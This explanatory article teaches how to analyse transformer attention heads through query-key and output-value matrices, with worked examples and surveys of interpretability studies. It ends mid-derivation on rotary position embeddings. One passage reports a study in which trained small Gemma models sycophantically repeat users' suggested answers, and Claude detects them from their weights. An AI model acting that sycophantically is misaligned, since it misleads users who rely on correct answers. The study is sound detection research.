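# Reading attention heads by splitting them into routing (query-key) and payload (output-value)

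## What does it mean to split an attention head into routing and payload?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Heads move information between positions in a text. In "the keys on the table", for instance, a head can carry the plural of "keys" forward to "table", where the model uses it to predict "are" rather than "is" as the next word. A head determines how much each earlier position contributes to the current one (routing) and what those positions contribute (payload).

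In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote routing as a single matrix, the query-key (QK) matrix, and payload as another, the output-value (OV) matrix. They say most of the mathematics was already explicit or implicit in earlier papers. Their contribution was to use it in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers how it arrives at its outputs.

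### From text to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector of d_model numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with d_model = 512, and large models now use values in the thousands.

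The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, and its starting value is the embedding. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the residual stream when it applies a matrix to the vector, and "writes to" it when it adds another vector back.

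Layers come in two kinds. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Only attention layers, each made up of several heads working in parallel, move information between positions.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at a position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the unembedding can be applied to each term separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one term for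 each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding.

### Deriving the two matrices

Vaswani and colleagues described a head by way of three small vectors. Call the position that receives information the destination and a position that supplies it a source. The destination's residual vector x_dest gives a query, and each source's vector x_source gives a key and a value:

    query = W_Q x_dest
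    key   = W_K x_source
    value = W_V x_source

Each of the three matrices has d_head rows and d_model columns, where d_head, the head dimension, is much smaller than d_model. The dot product of the destination's query and the source's key is the attention score for that pair. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask excludes sources later than the destination. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention weights, and the table of all these weights for one text is the head's attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix W_O expands the average back to d_model numbers.

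Now substitute the definitions. The score is (W_Q x_dest)^T (W_K x_source), which equals x_dest^T W_Q^T W_K x_source. The two matrices in the middle always occur together, so one can multiply them once and give the product a name, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. On the output side, W_O acts on a weighted sum of the vectors W_V x_source. A matrix applied to a weighted sum gives the same weighted sum of the separate results, so W_O can move inside the sum and meet W_V there. Their product is W_OV = W_O W_V. The whole head then comes down to three lines:

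    score  = x_dest^T W_QK x_source
    weight = softmax of the scores over all sources
    output = sum over sources of weight × W_OV x_source

Both matrices are square, with d_model rows and columns. W_QK takes the destination's vector and the source's vector and returns a number. It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. It is generally not symmetric, so a token of type A may attend strongly to a token of type B while B hardly attends to A. W_OV takes only the source's vector and returns another vector. If two destinations give the same source the same weight, that source therefore adds exactly the same vector to both.

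The original formula also divides each score by the square root of d_head. Vaswani and colleagues added this scaling because the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_head if their entries are independent with variance 1, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. When reading a head, we can absorb this constant into W_QK. Ferrando and colleagues, like many others, write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product, so their OV matrix is W_V W_O.

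The formula leaves out queries, keys and values because their individual entries have no meaning by themselves. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) points out that multiplying W_Q by M^-1 and W_K by M^T, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every attention score the same. This changes the numbers in the queries and keys, but not W_QK or the model's behavior. W_V and W_O can be changed in the same way.

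The products W_QK and W_OV have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, and a product cannot have a higher rank than the narrowest matrix in it. Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied have twelve heads with d_head = 64, so d_model = 768. Each W_OV then has 589,824 entries, but everything it transfers passes through 64 numbers. It discards at least 704 independent directions of the source vector and can write into at most 64 directions at the destination. W_QK is just as narrow on both its sides. Two heads can therefore use separate parts of the residual stream and barely affect each other. Low rank is also why nobody runs a model with the matrices multiplied out, which Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient". The two narrow factors of W_OV hold 98,304 numbers, about a sixth as many as the product.

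The derivation so far has treated each head as if it had an output matrix of its own. Vaswani and colleagues instead stacked the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplied that by one large matrix. The two descriptions agree. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block for each head, and the product of matrix and stack becomes a sum:

    W_O [r_1; r_2; ...] = W_O,1 r_1 + W_O,2 r_2 + ...

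Here r_1 is the weighted average of values from the first head, and W_O,1 is that head's block. Stacking is useful because hardware does one big multiplication faster than many small ones. The sum shows that each head adds its own vector to the residual stream and that no head uses the output of another head in the same layer. The heads are independent only in this computational sense, since training adjusts them all together and several can share a task.

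Elhage and colleagues also left out biases (constant offsets), which can always be folded into the weights, and layer normalization, which rescales the residual vector before each layer uses it. Normalization too can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, except for a scale factor that varies with the vector. Many current models also depart from the formula by applying position information directly to queries and keys, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

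### A head small enough to work by hand

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions and a text of three tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The third token is the destination. It is also one of its own sources, because a position can attend to itself. Ignore the scaling constant, and let the head have these matrices:

    W_QK = [ 0     0 ]      W_OV = [ 0  1 ]
           [ ln 8  0 ]             [ 1  0 ]

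Multiplying x_dest^T = (0, 1) by W_QK picks out the second row, (ln 8, 0). Each source's score is the dot product of that row with the source's vector, so the three scores are ln 8, 0 and 0. The softmax exponentiates them to 8, 1 and 1 and divides by their sum, 10. W_OV swaps the two coordinates of its input.

| Source | Vector | Score | Weight | After W_OV | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 0) | ln 8 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
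| Second token | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Third token (destination) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

The last column adds up to (0.2, 0.8), which is the head's output. Adding it to the residual stream at the third position changes the stream there from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1.8).

If the identity matrix replaces the swap, the output becomes (0.8, 0.2). If W_OV doubles the swapped vector, the output is (0.4, 1.6), and if W_OV is zero, the head adds nothing. The attention weights stay at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in every case, because the formula for the score does not include W_OV.

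We can also change the routing and keep the payload. If we restore the swap and set W_QK to zero, all scores are equal, so each source gets a weight of one third and the output is (2/3, 1/3). The vectors in the "After W_OV" column stay the same, and only the proportions in which the head mixes them change.

The same head also shows how arbitrary queries and keys are. Its W_QK could come from a query equal to the destination's second coordinate and a key equal to ln 8 times the source's first coordinate. Moving the factor ln 8 from the key to the query would change the keys but leave the scores identical.

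In this example, each coordinate could have its own meaning, such as "noun" for the first and "verb" for the second. Coordinates in real residual streams seldom have such clear meanings, so much of the literature works with features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent something a person can describe. Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so a single coordinate usually mixes several unrelated meanings.

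A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), each feature's weight, its activation, is zero or positive. Both halves of a head can be broken down by feature. W_OV is linear, so it transforms each feature in the sum separately. The attention score is bilinear, so it splits into one contribution for each pair of a destination feature and a source feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) analyse the score this way in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

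### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of source tokens as "completely separable" from what a head reads and writes. This is correct for the formula of a single head, as the worked example shows. But the head's output depends on both matrices, because the attention weights multiply the payload, which raises the question of whether it is legitimate to study either matrix alone.

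Elhage and colleagues explain the split with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model on a text and record every head's attention pattern, then run the same text again using the recorded weights instead of computing the scores. The output is the same, but in the second run every attention weight is a constant, so each head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them up. In the models they studied, which have no MLP layers, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens if we set normalization aside. We can therefore trace any logit back to the tokens exactly, path by path. To explain why the first run produced those attention weights, we have to study W_QK separately.

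With its attention weights frozen, the head is linear only for the text that produced those weights. Suppose we freeze the toy head's weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and double the first source vector to (2, 0). The frozen head gives (0.2, 1.6), with the first token's contribution doubled, as linearity requires. The real head gives roughly (0.03, 1.94), because doubling the vector also raises the first token's score to ln 64, which gives it 97 percent of the attention. Freezing therefore gives an exact account of how the head produced its output on the recorded text, but it can't predict what the head would do with another text.

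In a full-sized model, normalization and the MLP layers are nonlinear too. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the softmax weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of the MLP layers in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The resulting linear system reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million, which is about the size of rounding error at standard 32-bit precision, so the algebra also holds in real networks. Golden also found that the match holds only at the exact input and fails even for nearby inputs, so each new text needs new matrices.

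A frozen pattern in this sense belongs to one text, but some heads have patterns that stay nearly the same across texts. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) identified the heads whose patterns varied least and, halfway through training, replaced those patterns with fixed averages, while the values still came from the current text. With a quarter of the heads replaced in a model of 124 million parameters, final perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 0.77 percent higher than with ordinary attention. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled that increase, and replacing more heads raised perplexity further. This suggests that for a minority of heads the routing depends mostly on position, while the payload still changes with the text. It does not show that the same swap would do as little harm to a finished model, because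 the rest of this network had the second half of training to adjust.

Freezing has since become routine. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call it a "standard approach" in *Circuit Tracing*, where they map how features in a language model influence one another on a given prompt. They freeze the normalization factors as well. They acknowledge that their maps show what information passed between positions but not why it moved.

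In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after an opening bracket and the letter N, and it correctly produces "DAG". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a clear path to the answer on the map, but "National" has almost none. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mattered mainly by changing where heads attended, which the map doesn't show because it holds attention patterns fixed. An early head's payload can also affect a later head's routing, because it becomes part of the vectors from which the later head computes its scores. The separation is therefore cleaner inside one head than across a whole model.

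Opinions differ on which half of a head is harder to understand. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV half opaque and the QK half "already legible", because anyone can plot an attention pattern and look at it. The difficulty that Ameisen and colleagues report is on the QK side. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a plotted pattern and W_QK are different objects. The plot for the toy head would show 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which is easy to read. But it takes W_QK to see that the first token drew the attention because of its first coordinate, or that a destination with the vector (1, 0) would have spread its attention evenly over all three sources.

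## What can be read from a head's weights alone?

The raw entries of W_QK and W_OV are hard to read because they refer to coordinates of the residual stream rather than to tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. They could compute each table without running the model, so the table covers every pair of tokens, including pairs that don't appear in any test text.

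### Two tables over the vocabulary

Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column for each token, and W_U the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token. In the first layer, if we leave position aside, the residual vector at each position is simply the embedding of the token there. Putting embeddings in place of x_dest and x_source gives

    QK table = W_E^T W_QK W_E     (row: destination, column: source)
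    OV table = W_U W_OV W_E       (row: output, column: source)

Each entry of the QK table is the attention score between two tokens. Each entry of the OV table is the amount a source token adds to an output token's logit when the head attends only to that source token. With less attention, the amount shrinks in proportion.

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, these tables describe everything the heads do, apart from position and normalization. The logits are the sum of each head's contribution and a direct term, W_U W_E, which links each token to its likely successors. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often covers pairs that general rules of grammar would not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

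Take the two-dimensional head worked through above, and suppose its model has only two tokens, A with the vector (1, 0) and B with the vector (0, 1), and unembeds with the same vectors. W_E and W_U are then identity matrices, so the tables are just W_QK and W_OV:

    QK table        source A   source B
    destination A      0          0
    destination B     ln 8        0

    OV table        source A   source B
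    output A           0          1
    output B           1          0

B attends strongly to an earlier A, and an attended A raises the logit of B. So once an A has occurred, the head makes it more likely that a B will be followed by another B. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram, because it involves three tokens and any number of others may lie between the source and the destination. The large entries in the tables of their one-layer models included these:

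| Source | Destination | Output made likelier | Origin of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | mind | English idiom |
| Israel | K | nes | "Knesset", the Israeli parliament, in pieces |
| Ralph | R | alph | A name that the tokenizer sometimes splits |
| lambda | $\ | lambda | LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| nbsp | >& | nbsp | HTML code for a non-breaking space |

The "Ralph" pattern exists because the tokenizer has a single token for the name with a space in front of it, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The head attends from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and promotes "alph". Some combinations, such as "keep… in bay", are unwanted by-products of storing a three-token pattern in two tables.

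### Billions of readable entries

Each entry has a plain meaning, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, or someone who knows what it means to query a large database. Each step of the calculation is clear, but nobody can hold all of it in mind. The entries are far from independent, since two narrow matrices with 6.4 million numbers between them determine the entire table. A much shorter readable description may therefore exist, but the matrices don't provide one because their numbers have no individual meanings.

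Single entries can also mislead. The softmax compares the scores of different sources for one destination, so adding the same constant to a whole row of the QK table does not change the attention pattern. A source with a score of 5 in one row may get less attention than a source with a score of 3 in another. A zero in the OV table does not prove that the model ignores that pair of tokens, because another head may attend to the same source and affect the same output token. A few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly by relative position, which the QK table as written above leaves out.

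### Testing for copying

When Elhage and colleagues read the largest entries, they mostly found copying. An attended token raised its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table directed attention toward tokens that could plausibly come next. The "lambda" and "nbsp" patterns are examples. To detect copying without reading billions of entries, they used eigenvalues.

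An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. An eigenvector of an OV table is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they can be pictured as two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words, where attending to one group raises its own logits and lowers the other's. A random matrix has many complex eigenvalues and about as many positive as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

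Here are three possible OV tables for the vocabulary of A and B, written row by row:

| Name | OV table | Attending to A adds | Attending to B adds | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | [2, −1], [−1, 2] | A +2, B −1 | A −1, B +2 | 3 and 1 |
| Swapper | [0, 1], [1, 0] | A 0, B +1 | A +1, B 0 | 1 and −1 |
| A-promoter | [4, 3], [−2, −1] | A +4, B −2 | A +3, B −1 | 2 and 1 |

The copier turns the combination (1, −1), or "A and not B", into (3, −3), which gives the eigenvalue 3. The swapper, our earlier toy head, turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so one of its eigenvalues is negative. The test classifies both correctly, but it misclassifies the A-promoter as a copier because the A-promoter also has only positive eigenvalues. The A-promoter raises A's logit whichever token it attends to, and it lowers B's logit when it attends to B.

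This can happen because the A-promoter's eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are not perpendicular but only about 11 degrees apart. To build B = (0, 1) from them, we subtract three times (1, −1) from (3, −2), so two large pieces nearly cancel. The table doubles (3, −2) and leaves (1, −1) alone, which spoils the cancellation and gives (3, −1). Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal of an OV table holds each token's effect on its own logit. For the A-promoter, both sums are 3.

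"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that 10 of the 12 heads in one of its one-layer models copy, according to the eigenvalue test. Reading the entries by hand and looking at the diagonal gave the same impression. The paper treats the statistic as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. The test takes little compute because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so those of the 50,000-by-50,000 table can all be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix.

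How well a head appears to copy can depend on the measure. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines induction heads in models that fill in masked tokens. These heads find an earlier place with a matching context and copy the token from there. In a random sample of 26 tokens, the OV table of one such head was clearly diagonal, but over the full vocabulary, the copied token received the highest logit for only about one source token in five. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw a looser kind of copying, in which heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. A model needs this information to predict "are" from "keys".

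Eigenvalues can also describe routing. Positive eigenvalues of the QK table suggest that tokens attend to tokens like themselves. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) relates the complex eigenvalues of W_QK to the behavior of heads.

### Routing in the first layer of GPT-2

Few language models have only one layer, but every model has a first one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. At that point the residual stream holds only a token embedding e and a position embedding p, so up to normalization the score is

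    (e_dest + p_dest)^T W_QK (e_source + p_source) + b^T (e_source + p_source)

where b comes from the bias of the query. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and the term that pairs the two token embeddings is the QK table.

For the destination "iens", the highest-scoring source among all 50,257 tokens was " sap" in both head 4 and head 7, which completes "sapiens". In head 7, the highest-scoring sources for " Jackson" were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Heads like these seem to reassemble words and names that the tokenizer has split. Kamoda and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the scores pick out token pairs that often occur together in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40. Head 1 has a strong diagonal in its QK table, so tokens attend to copies of themselves.

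Kamoda and colleagues also compared the weights with attention on real text. The position terms favor nearby tokens, and for head 7 those terms alone predicted the average attention pattern well. They didn't for head 1, which the researchers attributed to that head's strong preference for identical tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares heads' behavior with what token types alone would predict. It likewise lists head 1 among the heads whose attention is entirely predictable from token type. Induction heads in layers 5 to 7 are near the opposite end of its ranking, because their attention depends on context and a table over single tokens can't predict it.

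### Scoring payloads against known relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, made the OV table into a general search tool called MAPS. The user first writes down a relation as a list of token pairs. For "country to capital", the list includes (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's score is the share of pairs in which the source token strongly promotes its partner:

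    score = (number of pairs (s, t) with t among the top k outputs for s) / (number of pairs)

Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations and models, and to 25 for the Llama 3.1 models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens often contains several versions of a word. For copying, they used a stricter k of 1 or 3. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15 percent.

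They applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama 3.1. The relations included first letters, past tenses, capitals and Spanish translations. To see whether the 15 percent threshold was too lenient, they also scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the real heads.

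Next, they tested whether the scores predict what heads do when the model runs. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama 3.1 8B, when they forced heads to attend only to the source word, the correlation between the score from the weights and the observed score was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. The correlation often stayed that high when heads could attend freely, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for "word to last letter" and from 0.88 to 0.45 for copying in Pythia 6.9B.

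A causal test set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured how often the model still answered correctly, then repeated this with the same number of random heads for comparison.

| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B | Copying | 150 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
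| Llama 3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Removing Pythia's capital heads did specific damage, since accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90 percent. But removing its heads for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") also cut accuracy on control tasks from 92 to 63 percent. A model may not need a head even if that head can perform a mapping. For example, MAPS found heads in Llama 3.1 70B that can map nouns to pronouns, but the model could still do the task without them, perhaps because other components can do it too.

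A list of relations misses any relation that the researchers didn't think to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore also took, for each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV enlarges most and the five outputs that each token promotes most. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe any pattern, and it reported one for 62 percent of the heads. One Pythia head maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade", and a head in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber". Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80 percent of a sample, and most of the errors were cases where GPT-4o reported a pattern that the checkers couldn't see.

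Later work has applied this approach to other models and automated more of it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weights of heads in CLIP, a model that links images and text, into single directions. This can separate "red" from "green" within a head that an earlier method had labeled only as encoding colors. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level transformers, without their embeddings and unembeddings. Claude computed QK and OV products without being told to, and in all 15 runs it named the transformer's one measured induction head. In two of the three transformers, it also named heads that hardly behave like induction heads. When asked which language each transformer had learned, it answered "English" every time, though one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. W_QK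 and W_OV can thus show the form of a computation without a vocabulary table, but they don't identify the characters.

### Capacity and use

An OV table describes a head that reads raw embeddings and writes directly to the logits, and few heads in a deep model do both. A head in the first layer reads embeddings, but later layers process much of what it writes. A head in the last layer writes almost directly to the logits, but it reads vectors that every earlier layer has altered. The QK table also assumes that the head reads raw embeddings, which is no longer true from the second layer on.

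Elhelo and Geva partly corrected for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before computing most of their tables. But GPT-4o still reported patterns for only 20 to 60 percent of heads in the early and last layers, compared with 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper ones. Elhelo and Geva suspect that early heads compute general-purpose features that have no equivalent in the output vocabulary. The tables worked better than one might expect for words split into several tokens, which have no single embedding. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation with actual outputs was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. A table of token pairs cannot express an operation on whole idioms or on positions.

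A head also may not always perform an operation that its weights implement. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a MAPS score of 0.88 for copying names. When a name followed "This is a document about", the head promoted it in only 23 percent of cases. When the prompt first showed two other names, each followed by its copy, and then gave the name to be copied, the head promoted it in 92 percent. The OV table is the same in both cases, so the increase is probably because the head paid more attention to the name in the second prompt.

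Kundu ran into this gap when testing whether Claude could detect sycophancy, here meaning repeating whatever answer the user suggests. The test used three pairs of small Gemma models from Google. In each pair, one model had learned to repeat the suggestion and the other to answer correctly. Claude received the weights, this time with the embeddings, and picked the sycophantic model in all six runs. It did so by finding late heads whose OV tables strongly copy answer labels such as "A" and "B". But on 200 new prompts, those heads gave only about 8 percent of their attention to the user's suggestion, too little to pass the check Kundu had set in advance. When Claude could also look at attention patterns, it named other heads, and these passed every time. Kundu did not remove the heads that failed, so they may still matter, because a head that gives a token 8 percent of its attention can have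 a large effect if its OV matrix amplifies that token enough.

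## Which parts of the factors does the model's behaviour fix?

A trained model stores W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, not the products W_QK and W_OV. Many different sets of stored matrices give exactly the same model behaviour, so what one coordinate of a head's keys represents, or whether two keys point in similar directions, can change without changing what the head does.

### Different factors, same head

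Recall that we can multiply W_Q and W_K by suitable matrices without changing W_QK. If M is any invertible matrix with d_head rows and columns, the new factors are M W_Q and M^-T W_K, where M^-T is the transpose of M's inverse:

    (M W_Q)^T (M^-T W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

In the same way, N W_V and W_O N^-1 give the same W_OV for any invertible N of that size.

Suppose a head has d_head = 2 and M triples the second coordinate of every query. Then M^-T divides the second coordinate of every key by three.

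| | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| First key | (1, 1) | (1, 1/3) |
| Second key | (1, −1) | (1, −1/3) |
| Scores | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Cosine between the keys | 0 | 0.8 |

The two keys are perpendicular in one version and only 37 degrees apart in the other, yet the head attends in the same way.

Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that d_head² of the numbers in W_Q and W_K are redundant, because M has d_head² entries. In a head with d_head = 64 and d_model = 768, that is 4,096 of the 98,304 numbers the two matrices hold together, or one in 24. The same share of W_V and W_O is redundant.

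*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem showing that, for attention without rotary position embeddings (described below), the model's behavior also fixes the products W_QK and W_OV of each head. The theorem assumes that the four matrices of each head have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same W_QK. If two such layers give the same output for every possible input, they can differ only in the order of their heads and in the choice of M and N for each head.

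The condition "every possible input" matters because the vectors that reach a head in a real model may leave some directions unused. Standard layer normalization, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, so the coordinates sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every entry in a row of W_QK then changes no score. Tran and colleagues subtract each row's mean before they compare heads from two models.

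Across the whole model, behaviour doesn't fix the individual entries of the products either. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so we could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation P turns W_QK into P W_QK P^T and W_E into P W_E. The rotations cancel in the vocabulary tables, which is a good reason to read the tables rather than the raw products. Tran and colleagues add that this freedom is exact only in models with root-mean-square (RMS) normalization, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean.

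### Measurements that depend on the choice

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a quantity that differs between equivalent sets of weights is not a property of the function the model computes. The lengths of keys, the angles between them and their principal components can all differ in this way. The set of residual-stream directions from which a head forms its queries stays the same, because W_Q and M W_Q ignore exactly the same directions for any invertible matrix M.

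One of their examples is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during text generation by discarding some of the stored keys. It chooses them by the cosine similarity between keys, so two equivalent versions of a model could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice. They object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, and they propose a distance that M cannot change:

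    distance² = average over queries of (query · key_1 − query · key_2)²

This is the average squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. With the single query in the table above, it is 4 for both sets of weights.

Researchers often rank heads by gradients, meaning how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each head's weights, and these rankings have the same weakness. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied W_Q in each head by a constant and divided W_K by the same constant. The predictions stayed the same, but in 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after was only one in three. Kim also removed 22 heads from a sentiment classifier according to each ranking. The two selections differed in four heads, and the resulting accuracies were 51 and 95 percent. This was the largest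 gap in 14 such tests, so it may not be typical. In the eight public models that Kim examined, queries and keys were already somewhat out of balance, but correcting this took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Measuring the effect of removing a head avoids the problem, because that effect doesn't depend on how the weights divide the scale.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact about that model, but say that researchers must show that it recurs across training runs before drawing a general conclusion. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give a reason to doubt that all of it would recur. In an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the matrix W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T never changes. It describes how queries and keys divide the scale between them, so in this setting the random starting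 weights determine that division. When Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with ordinary finite steps, such quantities stayed roughly constant while the model learned, although some drifted in long runs.

### What softmax ignores

Many models add a bias to each query and key. Multiplying out the score then gives four terms:

    score = x_dest^T W_QK x_source + b_Q^T W_K x_source
            + x_dest^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

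The two terms on the second line don't involve the source, so they add the same amount to every score at a destination, which doesn't change the softmax output. The key bias b_K therefore has no effect, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. The query bias b_Q does have an effect, because its term in the first line raises some sources' scores relative to others at every destination, so the formula for GPT-2's first layer in the previous section includes a query bias but no key bias.

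A value bias b_V adds the constant vector W_O b_V to the head's output whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to one. Namazifar and colleagues consider this bias more important than the query bias, while Morrow calls it irrelevant. Both can be right, because the constant may be useful, but a model with an output bias can store it there instead.

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes softmax's shift invariance as one free constant for each destination in each head, so we can't compare raw scores between heads or between rows of the QK table. The difference between two sources' scores at the same destination is comparable across heads. A difference of ln 8 means one source gets eight times as much attention as the other in any head.

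Attention weights don't depend on the free constant, but they shrink as the text gets longer. An even spread gives each source 0.1 when there are ten sources and 0.001 when there are a thousand. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore multiply each weight by the number of available sources, so that 1 means an even share. The toy head's largest weight, 0.8 over three sources, becomes 2.4. They count attention as high when this value is above a cutoff between 1.5 and 2.5, because the distribution of values bends in that range in the three small models they studied. They chose the cutoff separately for each task and say it is unclear how well this would work elsewhere.

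### Normalizing the residual vector

After we fold the learned gains of layer normalization into the weights, the score becomes

    score = x_dest^T W_QK x_source / (s_dest × s_source)

where s is the size of the residual vector at each position. The destination's size divides all of that destination's scores, so it makes the attention sharper or flatter without changing the order of the sources. The source's size can change the order.

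In the earlier example of freezing, doubling the first source vector from (1, 0) to (2, 0) gave that source 97 percent of the attention. With RMS normalization, the doubling would have changed nothing, because both vectors normalize to the same vector. A component's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the vector. If an earlier layer adds something large and unrelated to a source, everything else in that source contributes less to the score and to the payload. W_QK and W_OV still show which components a head responds to, but the strength of the response depends on the text.

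Some versions of layer normalization also add a learned constant to the vector. After multiplication by W_Q, this constant acts as a query bias, even if the heads have no biases of their own.

### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the token embeddings, which leaves the formula for the score unchanged. Most later open models, including the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, ranging in the original design from one radian per position to about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

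If R(t) stands for all these rotations at position t, the score is

    (R(t_dest) W_Q x_dest)^T (R(t_source) W_K x_source)
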